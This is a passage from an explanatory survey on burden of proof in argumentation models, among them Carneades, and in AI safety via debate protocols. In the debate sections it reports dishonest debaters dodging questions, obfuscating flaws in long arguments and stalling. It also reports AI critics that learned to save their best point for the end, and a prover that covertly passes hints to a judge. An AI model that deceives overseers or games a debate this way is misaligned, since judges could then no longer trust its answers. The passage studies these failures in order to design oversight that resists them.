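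The burden of claiming, like the ban on new arguments in competitive debating, would probably not exclude O2, the argument in version A that the call log contains the disputed call. A margin β could help. Suppose that O2 has a weight of 0.6 and P2, which denies the call, has a weight of 0.4. With β = 0, O2 defeats P2 and the opponent wins. If the opponent has an inverted burden on the call and β = 0.3, O2 needs a weight above 0.7. Its weight is too low, so P2 defeats it and P1 stands.

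The 2011 model allows different standards for different statements, so a judge could require a wider margin for arguments that the other side had no turn to answer. The judge would still accept an invented log that looked convincing enough to receive a weight of 0.8. If a genuine log had a weight of 0.6, the judge would reject it, and the user would then install an update that breaks the login module.

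## Carneades: statements that hold until questioned

A weight or a margin applies to a whole argument, but an argument has several premises, and silence may mean something different for each of them. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, take an example from Dutch civil law. A plaintiff says that he has a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. Even if she never replies, this is not enough, because he has to bring evidence of the offer and the acceptance. Once he has brought witnesses, her silence counts against her, since the court must accept factual claims that she does not question. (The burden of contesting, as Prakken and Sartor describe it, does not require that evidence.)

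To represent statements that hold until questioned, a model must include a record of what the parties have said about each statement, as well as the arguments themselves. Gordon and colleagues named their model after Carneades, a Greek sceptic who stressed plausible reasoning, and implemented it as software.

### Three kinds of premise

An argument in Carneades has a set of premises and is either for (pro) or against (con) a statement. A statement has the status *stated* when someone first uses it in an argument, *questioned* once a party makes an issue of it, and *accepted* or *rejected* once somebody, such as a court, decides the matter. Here *accepted* and *rejected* describe decisions, not the labels of grounded semantics. A statement is *acceptable* if the arguments about it meet its standard of proof.

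Carneades has three types of premise. Ordinary premises always need support, assumptions need it only if someone questions them, and exceptions defeat an argument only if someone shows that they are true.

| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| stated | holds if the statement is acceptable | holds | defeats the argument if the statement is acceptable |
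| questioned | holds if the statement is acceptable | holds if the statement is acceptable | defeats the argument if the statement is acceptable |
| accepted | holds | holds | defeats the argument |
| rejected | fails | fails | has no effect |

An argument is applicable if all its ordinary premises and assumptions hold and no exception defeats it. (The 2007 paper has "defensible" for this.)

Suppose the proponent of the software update argues that it is safe because it passed the vendor's tests. That it passed is an ordinary premise, that the tests cover the login module is an assumption, and that the update removes an encryption check is an exception. The debate might then go as follows:

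1. The proponent produces the test report. The ordinary premise has support, nobody has questioned the assumption, and nobody has shown the exception. The argument is applicable.
2. The opponent asks whether the tests cover the login module. The assumption now needs support and has none, so the argument fails and the proponent has to answer.
3. The proponent produces a list of the modules tested, which includes the login module. The argument is applicable again.
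4. The opponent asks whether the update removes an encryption check. This changes nothing, because the opponent has to show that it does.

Under Prakken's 2005 protocol, a party could prolong a debate by repeatedly asking "why?". In Carneades, questioning an exception has no effect, so a party has fewer chances to do this.

### Who should have to produce the evidence

Gordon and colleagues treat the choice between an assumption and an exception as a matter of policy, and they usually give the burden of production to the party with better access to the evidence. They illustrate this with arguments from expert opinion, which people commonly test with a standard list of critical questions. Argumentation theorists disagreed about whether merely asking such a question defeats the argument until its proponent answers, or whether the questioner must first offer some evidence.

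Carneades allows either theory for each question separately. It assumes that the expert is credible and has based the opinion on evidence, so a sceptic only has to question these points. It treats the expert's unreliability and disagreement among experts as exceptions, which a sceptic has to show, because it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there has never been any.

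Two arguments may rely on opposite assumptions, and both assumptions hold as long as they have only been stated, not questioned. A judge who applied the model to a debate with few questions could therefore rely on a contradiction without noticing.

### Standards of proof

The standards in Carneades build on a model that Farley and Freeman published in 1995. According to Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, the burden of proof in that model filters the moves in a dialogue and determines when the dialogue ends and who has won.

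Farley and Freeman derived the strength of an argument from its form. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) explain in *Argumentation and Standards of Proof* that, in this model, a forward inference is "strong" if the premises usually imply the conclusion and "credible" if they only give some reason to believe it. An inference from an effect back to its cause is "weak". Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires at least one strong argument that the other side cannot defeat, and all the other side's arguments must be defeated. A weak argument can never meet that standard alone, even if nobody answers it. The model set a standard of proof only for the main claim, whereas in Carneades each statement can have its own.

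The 2007 version of Carneades ranked arguments without numbers, and Gordon and colleagues did not claim that its standards matched the legal ones. Gordon and Walton (2009), in *Proof Burdens and Standards*, introduced a version in which an audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight from 0 to 1. Let w⁺ be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a statement and w⁻ the weight of the strongest one against it, or 0 if there is none. The four legal standards are then:

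- *Scintilla of evidence*: there is at least one applicable argument for the statement.
- *Preponderance of the evidence*: there is such an argument, and w⁺ > w⁻.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: the statement meets the preponderance standard, w⁺ > α, and w⁺ − w⁻ > β.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: the statement meets the clear and convincing standard, and w⁻ < γ.

Each dialogue's rules have to set the thresholds α, β and γ. *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (van Gijzel and Prakken, 2012) gives an example with α = 0.3, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.6. With those values, the claim that the update is safe would be judged as follows.

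| w⁺ (safe) | w⁻ (not safe) | Scintilla | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | met | met | not met | not met |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | met | met | met | not met |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | met | met | met | met |
| 0.2 | no argument | met | met | not met | not met |

In the first row, the user should install the update under the preponderance standard but not under the clear and convincing standard, for which a lead of 0.2 is too small. In the second row, the lead is large enough, but the objection is too strong for the claim to meet the beyond reasonable doubt standard.

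Only the strongest argument on each side counts. Gordon and Walton do not add up the weights because they cannot assume that the arguments are independent. Ten objections to an update, for example, might all rest on the same log. This makes spreading less useful, since ten objections with a weight of 0.2 count for no more than one. But several independent pieces of evidence also count for no more than the strongest one, unless somebody combines them into a single argument and the audience gives it a new weight.

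### Unopposed arguments that fail

In the last row of the table, nobody has opposed the argument for safety, yet it fails the two higher standards. This cannot happen in Dung's theory, because his graphs have no weights to mark an argument as weak. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest rough equivalents between his semantics and the standards of proof. An argument in the grounded extension would be proved beyond doubt, one in every preferred extension beyond reasonable doubt, and one in only some preferred extensions by a scintilla of evidence. None of the semantics corresponds to the balance of probabilities. If the arrows in a debate's graph form no loops, all these semantics agree, so on this reading every accepted argument is proved beyond doubt, including those made by the last speaker.

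An unopposed argument in Carneades can also fail because an ordinary premise has no support. If O3, the unanswered encryption objection in version B, enters as an exception with no supporting argument, it has no effect, and P1 can stand even though the proponent never answered O3.

This protection depends on how someone records the debate. Carneades permits arguments with no premises, and these are always applicable because nothing in them can fail. If the person drawing the graph enters O3 as such an argument, it immediately meets the scintilla standard, and only a low weight can keep it from mattering.

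### Ties without undecided arguments

In Carneades, every statement either meets its proof standard or does not, so there is no undecided label. Gordon and colleagues prove that their definitions always give exactly one answer.

Suppose that P2 (the login module does not call the changed function) and O2 (it does) have equal weight, and that the standard is preponderance. Neither statement is acceptable. What happens to O1, the objection that the update breaks the login module, depends on its premises:

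- If O1 has the call as an ordinary premise, the premise fails and O1 drops out.
- If O1 has the absence of a call as an exception, nobody has shown the exception, and O1 still counts against the update.

Grounded semantics left all four arguments in this dispute undecided, whereas here the type of one premise settles whether the objection counts.

Some logicians, among them Makinson and Schlechta, think that a model should not settle such disputes and that "zombie arguments" should still be able to block others. Gordon and colleagues reply that whoever had the burden of proving the disputed statement did not meet it, so an argument that relies on the statement should fail too. This is a good reason if the parties knew in advance who had the burden. But if the judge chooses the premise types after the debate, a party may lose for failing to prove something that nobody had asked it to prove.

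### The objection from self-defence

Prakken and Sartor object that Carneades assigns standards of proof separately from burdens. In law, a court first decides which side must prove a point, and the standard then applies only to that side's statement. In Carneades every statement has a standard, and Gordon and Walton say that a party has met its burden of persuasion if the statement is acceptable at the end. By that definition, an accused whose plea of self-defence is acceptable has met a burden of persuasion, although the law puts that burden on the prosecution.

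Another objection is that the user has to change the model of a case partway through. At first the accused must produce some evidence of self-defence, so self-defence is modelled as an exception to the argument for punishment. If the evidence on both sides then leaves a reasonable doubt, neither "self-defence" nor "no self-defence" meets its standard of proof. The exception is therefore not established, and the model's outcome is punishment. To avoid this, the user has to remove the exception and make "no self-defence" an ordinary premise.

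The rewritten argument has its own problem. If the prosecution discredits the only defence witness but offers no positive evidence that there was no self-defence, the plea collapses. The ordinary premise "no self-defence" still fails because no argument supports it, so the accused goes free.

In the 2007 paper, Gordon and colleagues instead keep self-defence as an exception and change its standard of proof once the accused has produced evidence. Self-defence is then acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. This gives an acquittal when the evidence is balanced, and nobody has to rewrite the argument. But it does not help with the discredited witness. If there is no argument against self-defence, none can take priority, so the plea remains acceptable even though nothing supports it any more.

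The definitions allow a simple repair, which is to also require at least one applicable argument for self-defence. The plea would then succeed when the evidence is balanced and fail when its only witness is discredited. The combined standard could apply from the start, because one applicable argument is enough to meet it until the prosecution replies. Prakken and Sartor's first objection would remain, because the standard would still be attached to the accused's statement even though the prosecution has the burden.

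Gordon and Walton noted in 2009 that the representation has to change from stage to stage. Gordon and colleagues intend such changes, because they want the parties' moves to reallocate premise types and standards as a dialogue progresses. That is reasonable in a trial, where a judge rules on each change. A debate between AI systems would need either rules that specify every change in advance or a judge to make the changes during the debate. Prakken and Sartor instead built burdens into the arrows of a Dung graph.

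### Carneades as a Dung graph

Gordon and colleagues thought that models like Dung's could not handle their distinctions between premises. Van Gijzel and Prakken showed that a Dung graph can reproduce Carneades's results at any one stage of a dialogue. Their translation splits each argument into two steps and uses ASPIC+, a framework that builds such graphs from premises and rules.

The first step goes from the premises to the statement that the argument is applicable, and exceptions attack this step. The second step goes from that statement to the conclusion, and opposing arguments attack it if they are strong enough to prevent the conclusion from meeting its standard. Let a be an argument for a conclusion and b an applicable argument against that conclusion. Under the preponderance standard, b attacks the second step of a if w(a) ≤ w(b). Under the clear and convincing standard, b attacks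 that step if w(a) ≤ w(b) + β.

With weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.5 against, and β = 0.3, there is no arrow under preponderance, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. There is an arrow under the clear and convincing standard, because 0.7 is less than 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Raising the standard therefore adds an attack, even though neither debater has said anything new.

The translation also represents a missed threshold as an attack. If argument a has a weight of α or less under the clear and convincing standard, the translation adds an objection to it that has no premises and that nothing can attack. A premise that nobody has supported gets a mark that prevents any argument built on it from being accepted. The unopposed argument with a weight of 0.2 therefore fails because of an objection that the translation, not a debater, added to the graph.

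Van Gijzel and Prakken proved that the graph accepts exactly the statements that are acceptable in Carneades or already assumed by the audience. They also proved that the graph never contains a loop, so all of Dung's semantics give the same result. In a tie under preponderance, each argument's applicability attacks the other's conclusion. Neither attack is countered, so both conclusions are rejected rather than left undecided as in the Nixon diamond.

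Carneades forbids circular arguments, but the translation still works without that restriction. In one example, a traveller who can afford only one trip will go to Greece unless going to Italy, and to Italy unless going to Greece. These two rules create a loop in the graph. Grounded semantics accepts neither trip, while preferred semantics allows either one, so the user again needs a rule for choosing between them.

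The number of arguments can also grow exponentially. If each of n conclusions depends on the one before and has two arguments of its own, a naive program builds 2ⁿ combined arguments for the last one. Van Gijzel and Prakken sketch a remedy that works through the conclusions in order and keeps one acceptable argument for each.

### Assumptions in the last turn

Both the translation and Carneades take the status of every statement as given, and Carneades has no rules about turns or about when a dialogue ends. An assumption is "stated" whether the other side ignored it or had no turn to question it, so dropped and cut-off arguments get the same treatment.

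In version A, the opponent cites the call log in the last turn. The argument relies on the log coming from the current build. If that is an assumption, it holds only because the debate ended before the proponent could question it. A judge could correct for this by treating every assumption introduced in the last turn as questioned. O2 would then fail unless the opponent had also shown which build the log came from.

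This is milder than treating the whole argument as denied, which left every argument in the chain undecided. A last speaker who expects the question can answer it in advance. But the correction has no effect if the judge has recorded "the log came from an older build" as an exception, because the proponent would then need evidence but have no turn to present it. The principle of access to evidence favours an assumption here, since the opponent produced the log and should be able to identify the build. But an opponent who invented the log could also invent a build number, and the judge would have to check both.

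## OpenAI's debate proposal and its human experiments

Carneades has no rule for interpreting silence in the last turn of a debate. Researchers at OpenAI needed one when they began studying debate as a way to train AI systems. People can train a system by rewarding its good answers, but only if they can tell which answers are good. For questions too hard for the judge, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out what is wrong with the first one's answer.

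Both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. Once the systems are trained, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate. A wrong verdict in a single debate therefore matters less than it would in court, as long as honest debaters win often enough for training to favour honesty. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

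### Alaska or Bali

Their main example is the question of where to go on holiday, debated by two agents called Alice and Bob.

| Latest statement | Judge's likely opinion if the debate stopped here |
|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | unsure, since there may be a better place |
| Bob: Bali | Bali, because it sounds warmer |
| Alice: your passport won't arrive in time for Bali | Alaska |
| Bob: the expedited passport service takes only two weeks | Bali |

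Bob wins if the limit is two or four statements, and Alice wins if it is three. Grounded semantics produces the same odd-even pattern in a chain of attacks. The debates are chains by design, because an agent that switches to a new line of argument loses. If Alice answered "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should win, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

Irving and colleagues want a single line of argument because the full set of points for and against an answer may be far too large for anyone to read. For the same reason, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. They contrast this with competitive debating, which penalizes a team for every argument it fails to answer.

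### What the turn limit does in the formal version

In the formal version, a computer program H replaces the human judge. It reads the question q and the statements x₀, x₁ and so on, and outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. H has to run quickly, but the debaters have unlimited computing power. The condition for Alice to be able to win depends on the number of statements:

- With one statement, ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) = 1. There is a statement that convinces H.
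- With two, ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) = 1. There is a statement that convinces H whatever Bob replies.
- With three, ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂) = 1. There is a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice has an answer that convinces H.

Each further turn adds a "there is" for Alice or a "for every" for Bob. Nobody can answer the last statement, so only H can check it. In the three-statement game, Alice would win with a persuasive falsehood in the last turn if H could not recognise it as false.

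Irving and colleagues prove that such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. Letting one debater speak last does not undermine the proof, because H and the number of turns are chosen to fit the problem.

One of the proposal's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to 1,024, and how many are in the first half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After ten halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the debate stopped after five halvings, 32 numbers would remain, and a judge who could check only one would not know whom to believe.

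A human judge cannot be sure that the limit is long enough to settle the question. Irving and colleagues would therefore let a debater argue that the question cannot be settled in the time available. In a debate about a board game, for example, Alice might say that the game is too long to resolve in 100 moves. The two then play, and if Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, her claim stands. A debater must therefore argue successfully for a verdict of "undecided", which does not follow automatically when time runs out. The standard for accepting such an argument is hard to set, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know the answer.

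### Stopping when a debater resigns

Irving and colleagues intend the holiday debate to continue until one agent resigns because it does not believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The debate should not stop just because the judge feels sure. After Bob's first statement, the judge may think Bali is obviously right because they have forgotten about the passport.

A fixed limit gives the same result only if a debater would have resigned by then. The last argument is dropped if a debater resigns, but cut off if the limit ends the debate. As a practical test, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, "the model is not working". Version A of the software-update dispute fails this test because the verdict changes with every turn.

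"AI safety via debate" also suggests remedies for any advantage from speaking first or second. In the paper's own trial game, in which software revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, the second player had the advantage. The debaters could write their statements simultaneously, they could debate twice with the order reversed, or one side could receive extra points, as in the board game Go. These remedies make a debate fairer, but it can still end before the question is settled.

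### Physics debates between people

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to hold such debates, so OpenAI tested the idea with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a physics question, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

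In early versions, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or steer attention away from a weak point. The debates were unreliable even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues also worried about advantages from speaking first or last, and about whether attacking was easier than defending, a known problem in policy debate. They eventually adopted these rules:

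1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of a position and two to four supporting claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and with 250 characters in total.
3. If the rules allow another round, each debater concedes or challenges each objection.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The depth limit, which is the number of further rounds allowed, falls by one.
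5. When the depth limit reaches zero, or nobody challenges an objection, the judge decides the current round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The researchers made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. A debater could also cross-examine the opponent about an earlier statement. In principle, a copy of the opponent saved at the time of the statement gives the answer, so the opponent cannot adjust the statement's meaning to suit what happened later. With human debaters, the researchers had to approximate this, for example by using teammates who had not seen the later rounds.

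When debaters move simultaneously, both sides get the last word. In the final round, each debater writes objections that the other has no chance to answer.

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for people skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges recruited online now had five minutes for the final round. To find judges who could reason well but did not already know the physics, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

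### Two rules on silence

Under the first rule, a debater's argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. The structure of the debate depends on some assumption of this kind, because the judge sees one narrow dispute and has to trust everything the debaters left unchallenged. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a transcript should convince the judge only if the judge assumes the unchallenged answers were correct.

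Irving and colleagues describe a case in which this assumption is clearly justified. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. If it were not, Bob could win by revealing it, so he admits she is right if he leaves it hidden. His silence is informative because he would know exactly where the lie was and could expose it in a single move.

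The second rule covered what judges should infer when a debate ended because nobody had challenged an objection. If further rounds were still allowed, judges should assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection as valid if the debaters had argued about it, and that no other claim had an obvious objection that they would probably have accepted. Judges received no such instruction if the depth limit had reached zero.

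Suppose the software-update dispute has narrowed to whether the login module calls the changed function. The proponent says it does not (P2), and the opponent cites the call log (O2). The proponent may or may not object that the log came from an older build.

| Further rounds allowed | What the debaters do | What the judge should infer |
|---|---|---|
| at least one | the proponent does not object to the log | there is probably no obvious objection that the judge would have accepted |
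| at least one | the proponent objects, and the opponent concedes | the judge would probably have accepted the objection |
| at least one | the proponent objects, and the opponent challenges the objection | nothing yet, because the next round is about the build |
| none | the proponent does not object to the log | nothing from the silence |
| none | the proponent objects | nothing from the lack of an answer |

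O2 therefore gains credibility if the proponent had a real opportunity to contest it, but not if the debate had reached its limit. The judge still has to decide the last two cases on their merits, which works only if the dispute is simple enough by then, for instance if the log shows a build number. Silence is also weaker evidence when only one round remains, because the proponent may have a good objection that would take several rounds to establish.

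In version B, the proponent answers O1, the login objection, but not O3, the encryption objection. Suppose the proponent challenges O1 and concedes O3. The next round is then about O1 alone, and the proponent wins the debate by winning that round. Under grounded semantics the proponent would lose, because O3 defeats P1 on its own. The OpenAI rules discourage spreading, because every weak objection gives the other side another chance to win. But they can also let a mistaken objection keep a serious one from affecting the verdict. That does little harm in training, where the opponent learns to leave out the mistaken objection, but somebody deciding whether to install this update still needs to know about the encryption check.

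Barnes and colleagues were themselves "pretty sure" that the second rule misdescribed what judges should infer. Debaters concede objections for tactical reasons. Suppose an honest debater would win 90% of the time after conceding an objection, but only 80% of the time if the debate were decided on that objection. The debater should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection. What a judge should infer from a concession depends on how debaters decide when to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

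### Flaws that nobody can locate

The first rule had a more serious problem. In one of the 2019 debates, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, so under the first rule it counted as correct.

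Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. Both debaters know that a conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps in the long argument for it are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking ten steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. The original theory did not have this problem because it gave the debaters unlimited computing power, which let them always find the error.

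If judges reversed the default and rejected a long argument unless its proponent showed that it had no flaw, honest debaters could lose, because some true conclusions also need long arguments in which a few mistakes would be fatal. A dishonest critic could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater would be unable to prove otherwise within the limit. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics questions. Each already contained about 30 questions and answers when less than half of it was written out. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single one of them.

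The judge sees almost the same thing in both situations, a long argument that one debater trusts and the other does not. Any step the judge checks will almost always be correct, even if the argument is dishonest. The honest debater could reply that a critic should have been able to find a flaw if there were one. This may be true, but the debater may believe it because of experience with many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a judge who lacks it.

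In Carneades' terms, the first rule treats a hidden flaw as an exception that the critic must show, while the reversed rule treats the absence of flaws as an assumption that the proponent must support. Either rule gives the wrong verdict in some cases, and the judge cannot tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later let the critic win if neither side can locate a flaw, which means that some correct arguments are rejected.

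Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted for two kinds of argument, those short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw and those that fail only if they have many flaws. If 300 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, ten random checks of a failed argument would find at least one bad step about 97% of the time. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

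The evidence for the problem is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that they had mostly written examples and judged them by eye, and had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. Neither OpenAI write-up reports how often judges decided correctly under the final rules, so it is unclear how close the experiments came to 90%.

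### Paying for another round

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had also introduced recursion payments to stop dishonest debaters from stalling. When they picked a debater at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest one could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching a point the judge could decide. With recursion payments, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next topic. If both are, one of them is picked at random to do so.

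An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can take the penalty several times, expose the mistake, and recover the loss by winning. A dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps taking the penalty without finding one. The penalty also discourages debaters from asking "why?" after every statement, which Prakken's 2005 protocol lets them do without penalty.

Suppose a win is worth one point and a debater who takes another round has 0.05 points deducted. In version A, a proponent who can show that the call log came from an older build would accept the deduction to say so after O2. If the proponent declines, O2 counts as dropped, not cut off. But the silence shows only that the proponent did not expect a reply to raise the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. A larger deduction would make debates shorter and silence less informative.

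Payments may also help when debaters save their best point for the end. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, discusses AI critics that learned to do this in training. A commenter recommends recursion payments because the other side could then buy a round to answer.

They do not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest debater who knows only that an argument has a flaw somewhere has to guess where it is, and must pay again after each wrong guess. The debater will probably do better to stop paying, and under the first rule the flawed argument then counts as correct.

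## Three protocols with proofs: who loses when no flaw is shown

When both debaters know that a long argument contains a mistake but neither can find it, the rules must determine who loses. Three later protocols do this in different ways, each with a proof that honesty is advantageous under certain conditions. Their designers present them as games and computations, so reading them as ways to allocate a burden of proof is an interpretation, but it fits because each protocol has a rule for arguments that nobody has shown to be wrong.

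All three protocols narrow a dispute to a single point that people can check, so a statement does not win just because it came last. The default verdict matters for the rest of the argument, which nobody checks.

### The opponent must find the faulty step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, make the proponent write out its whole argument. The simplest version has three stages:

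1. The proponent writes down every step that leads to its answer.
2. The opponent names one step as a mistake.
3. The judge checks that step, using only the earlier steps it depends on. The proponent wins the debate if the step is correct and loses if it is not.

The name refers to the limited work required of the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations, while the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

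A second version deals with questions on which people disagree. For each step in order, the proponent gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. The debaters then draw a random number together, which sets the answer to yes with that probability and otherwise to no, and the argument continues from that answer. The opponent may stop the debate after any step. If it does, the judge puts that step to a sample of people, and the proponent wins if its probability was close enough to the share who say yes. If the opponent never stops the debate, the answer that the steps lead to stands.

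In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the opponent wins unless close to three quarters of them find such a flaw.

The opponent therefore has the burden of proof for every step and concedes any step it does not challenge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) write in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the proponent wins if nobody stops the debate. In the protocol they reproduce, however, the result is the computed answer, which may be no. An unchallenged step is also only approximately right. They show that a proponent can shift its probabilities too slightly for a challenge to succeed, and use those shifts to give the judge hints about an unrelated matter.

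The opponent's silence matters even more after training, when people no longer judge the debates. The user then trusts the proponent's answer unless the opponent objects. This is reasonable if the assumptions hold, because the opponent can find any mistake by repeating the computation and can object after every step, including the last, so no step goes unchallenged for lack of a chance to respond.

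The opponent gets only one challenge, so, as under OpenAI's rules, a mistaken objection can keep a serious one from affecting the verdict. The proof relies on an honest opponent being able to choose the right step to challenge.

The main drawback is how much the proponent must write. For a software update, the proponent would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem for uncertain human answers also excludes fragile arguments. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ, for some modest K. An average of many people's answers meets this condition easily, but a test of whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

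The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but does not depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol's constants give almost 20 million answers for a single challenge, because the check has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point. A practical version would have to accept a much rougher check.

The amount the judge has to read is a smaller problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that reading about log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate is enough for any problem that a circuit with s logic gates can solve. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

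### The prover must find the estimator's error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require the whole argument in writing. The proponent, called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
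2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These may imply a different probability for the current claim from the one the estimator gave earlier. If so, the prover gains points if it named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if it named the wrong one.
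5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, the estimator's probability is up against a human judgement.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator is sure that one subclaim is false. If the prover picks a subclaim for the last round and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten. Its average gain is zero, as it would be if it said "too high".

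The prover can gain only if it can tell the false subclaim from the others. In the paper's summary, the estimator "wins if neither player can locate a flaw". The burden of proof has moved from the critic to the author of the argument, much as a doctor must disprove negligence under Italian law.

This works only if the prover cannot hide what it knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two must be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot handle.

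### Stability and the two guarantees

The protocol's main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a suitable argument does well against any estimator. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover does badly, on average, against a good estimator.

An argument is suitable if it is stable and the prover can answer all its subclaims. Suppose each correct answer to a subclaim changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the changes are arranged. When ρ is low, small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to change the conclusion.

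Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim. An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward to no more than

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. A prover that is right half the time therefore earns little more than half of what an honest one could.

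An unstable argument breaks the first guarantee. Suppose ρ is set to 4 and an honest prover splits a true claim once, into 100 steps that must all be correct. The prover would earn 1/16, or 0.0625, against an honest estimator. But the estimator can falsely say that one step must be wrong and give each step a probability of 99%. The prover can then show an error of at most one percentage point, which earns it 0.01. The estimator is penalized only for that small error about one step, even though its lie about the main claim is large.

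The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the others, while the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim. The two can differ a lot. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 10% chance of being false, but the tenth is certainly false if the first nine are true. Three new co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected the error.

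### Rejecting true claims for safety's sake

For some true claims, the prover may be unable to find a stable argument. The protocol rejects these claims because it cannot distinguish an unstable argument for them from a false argument with a well-hidden flaw. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but does not help a dishonest prover.

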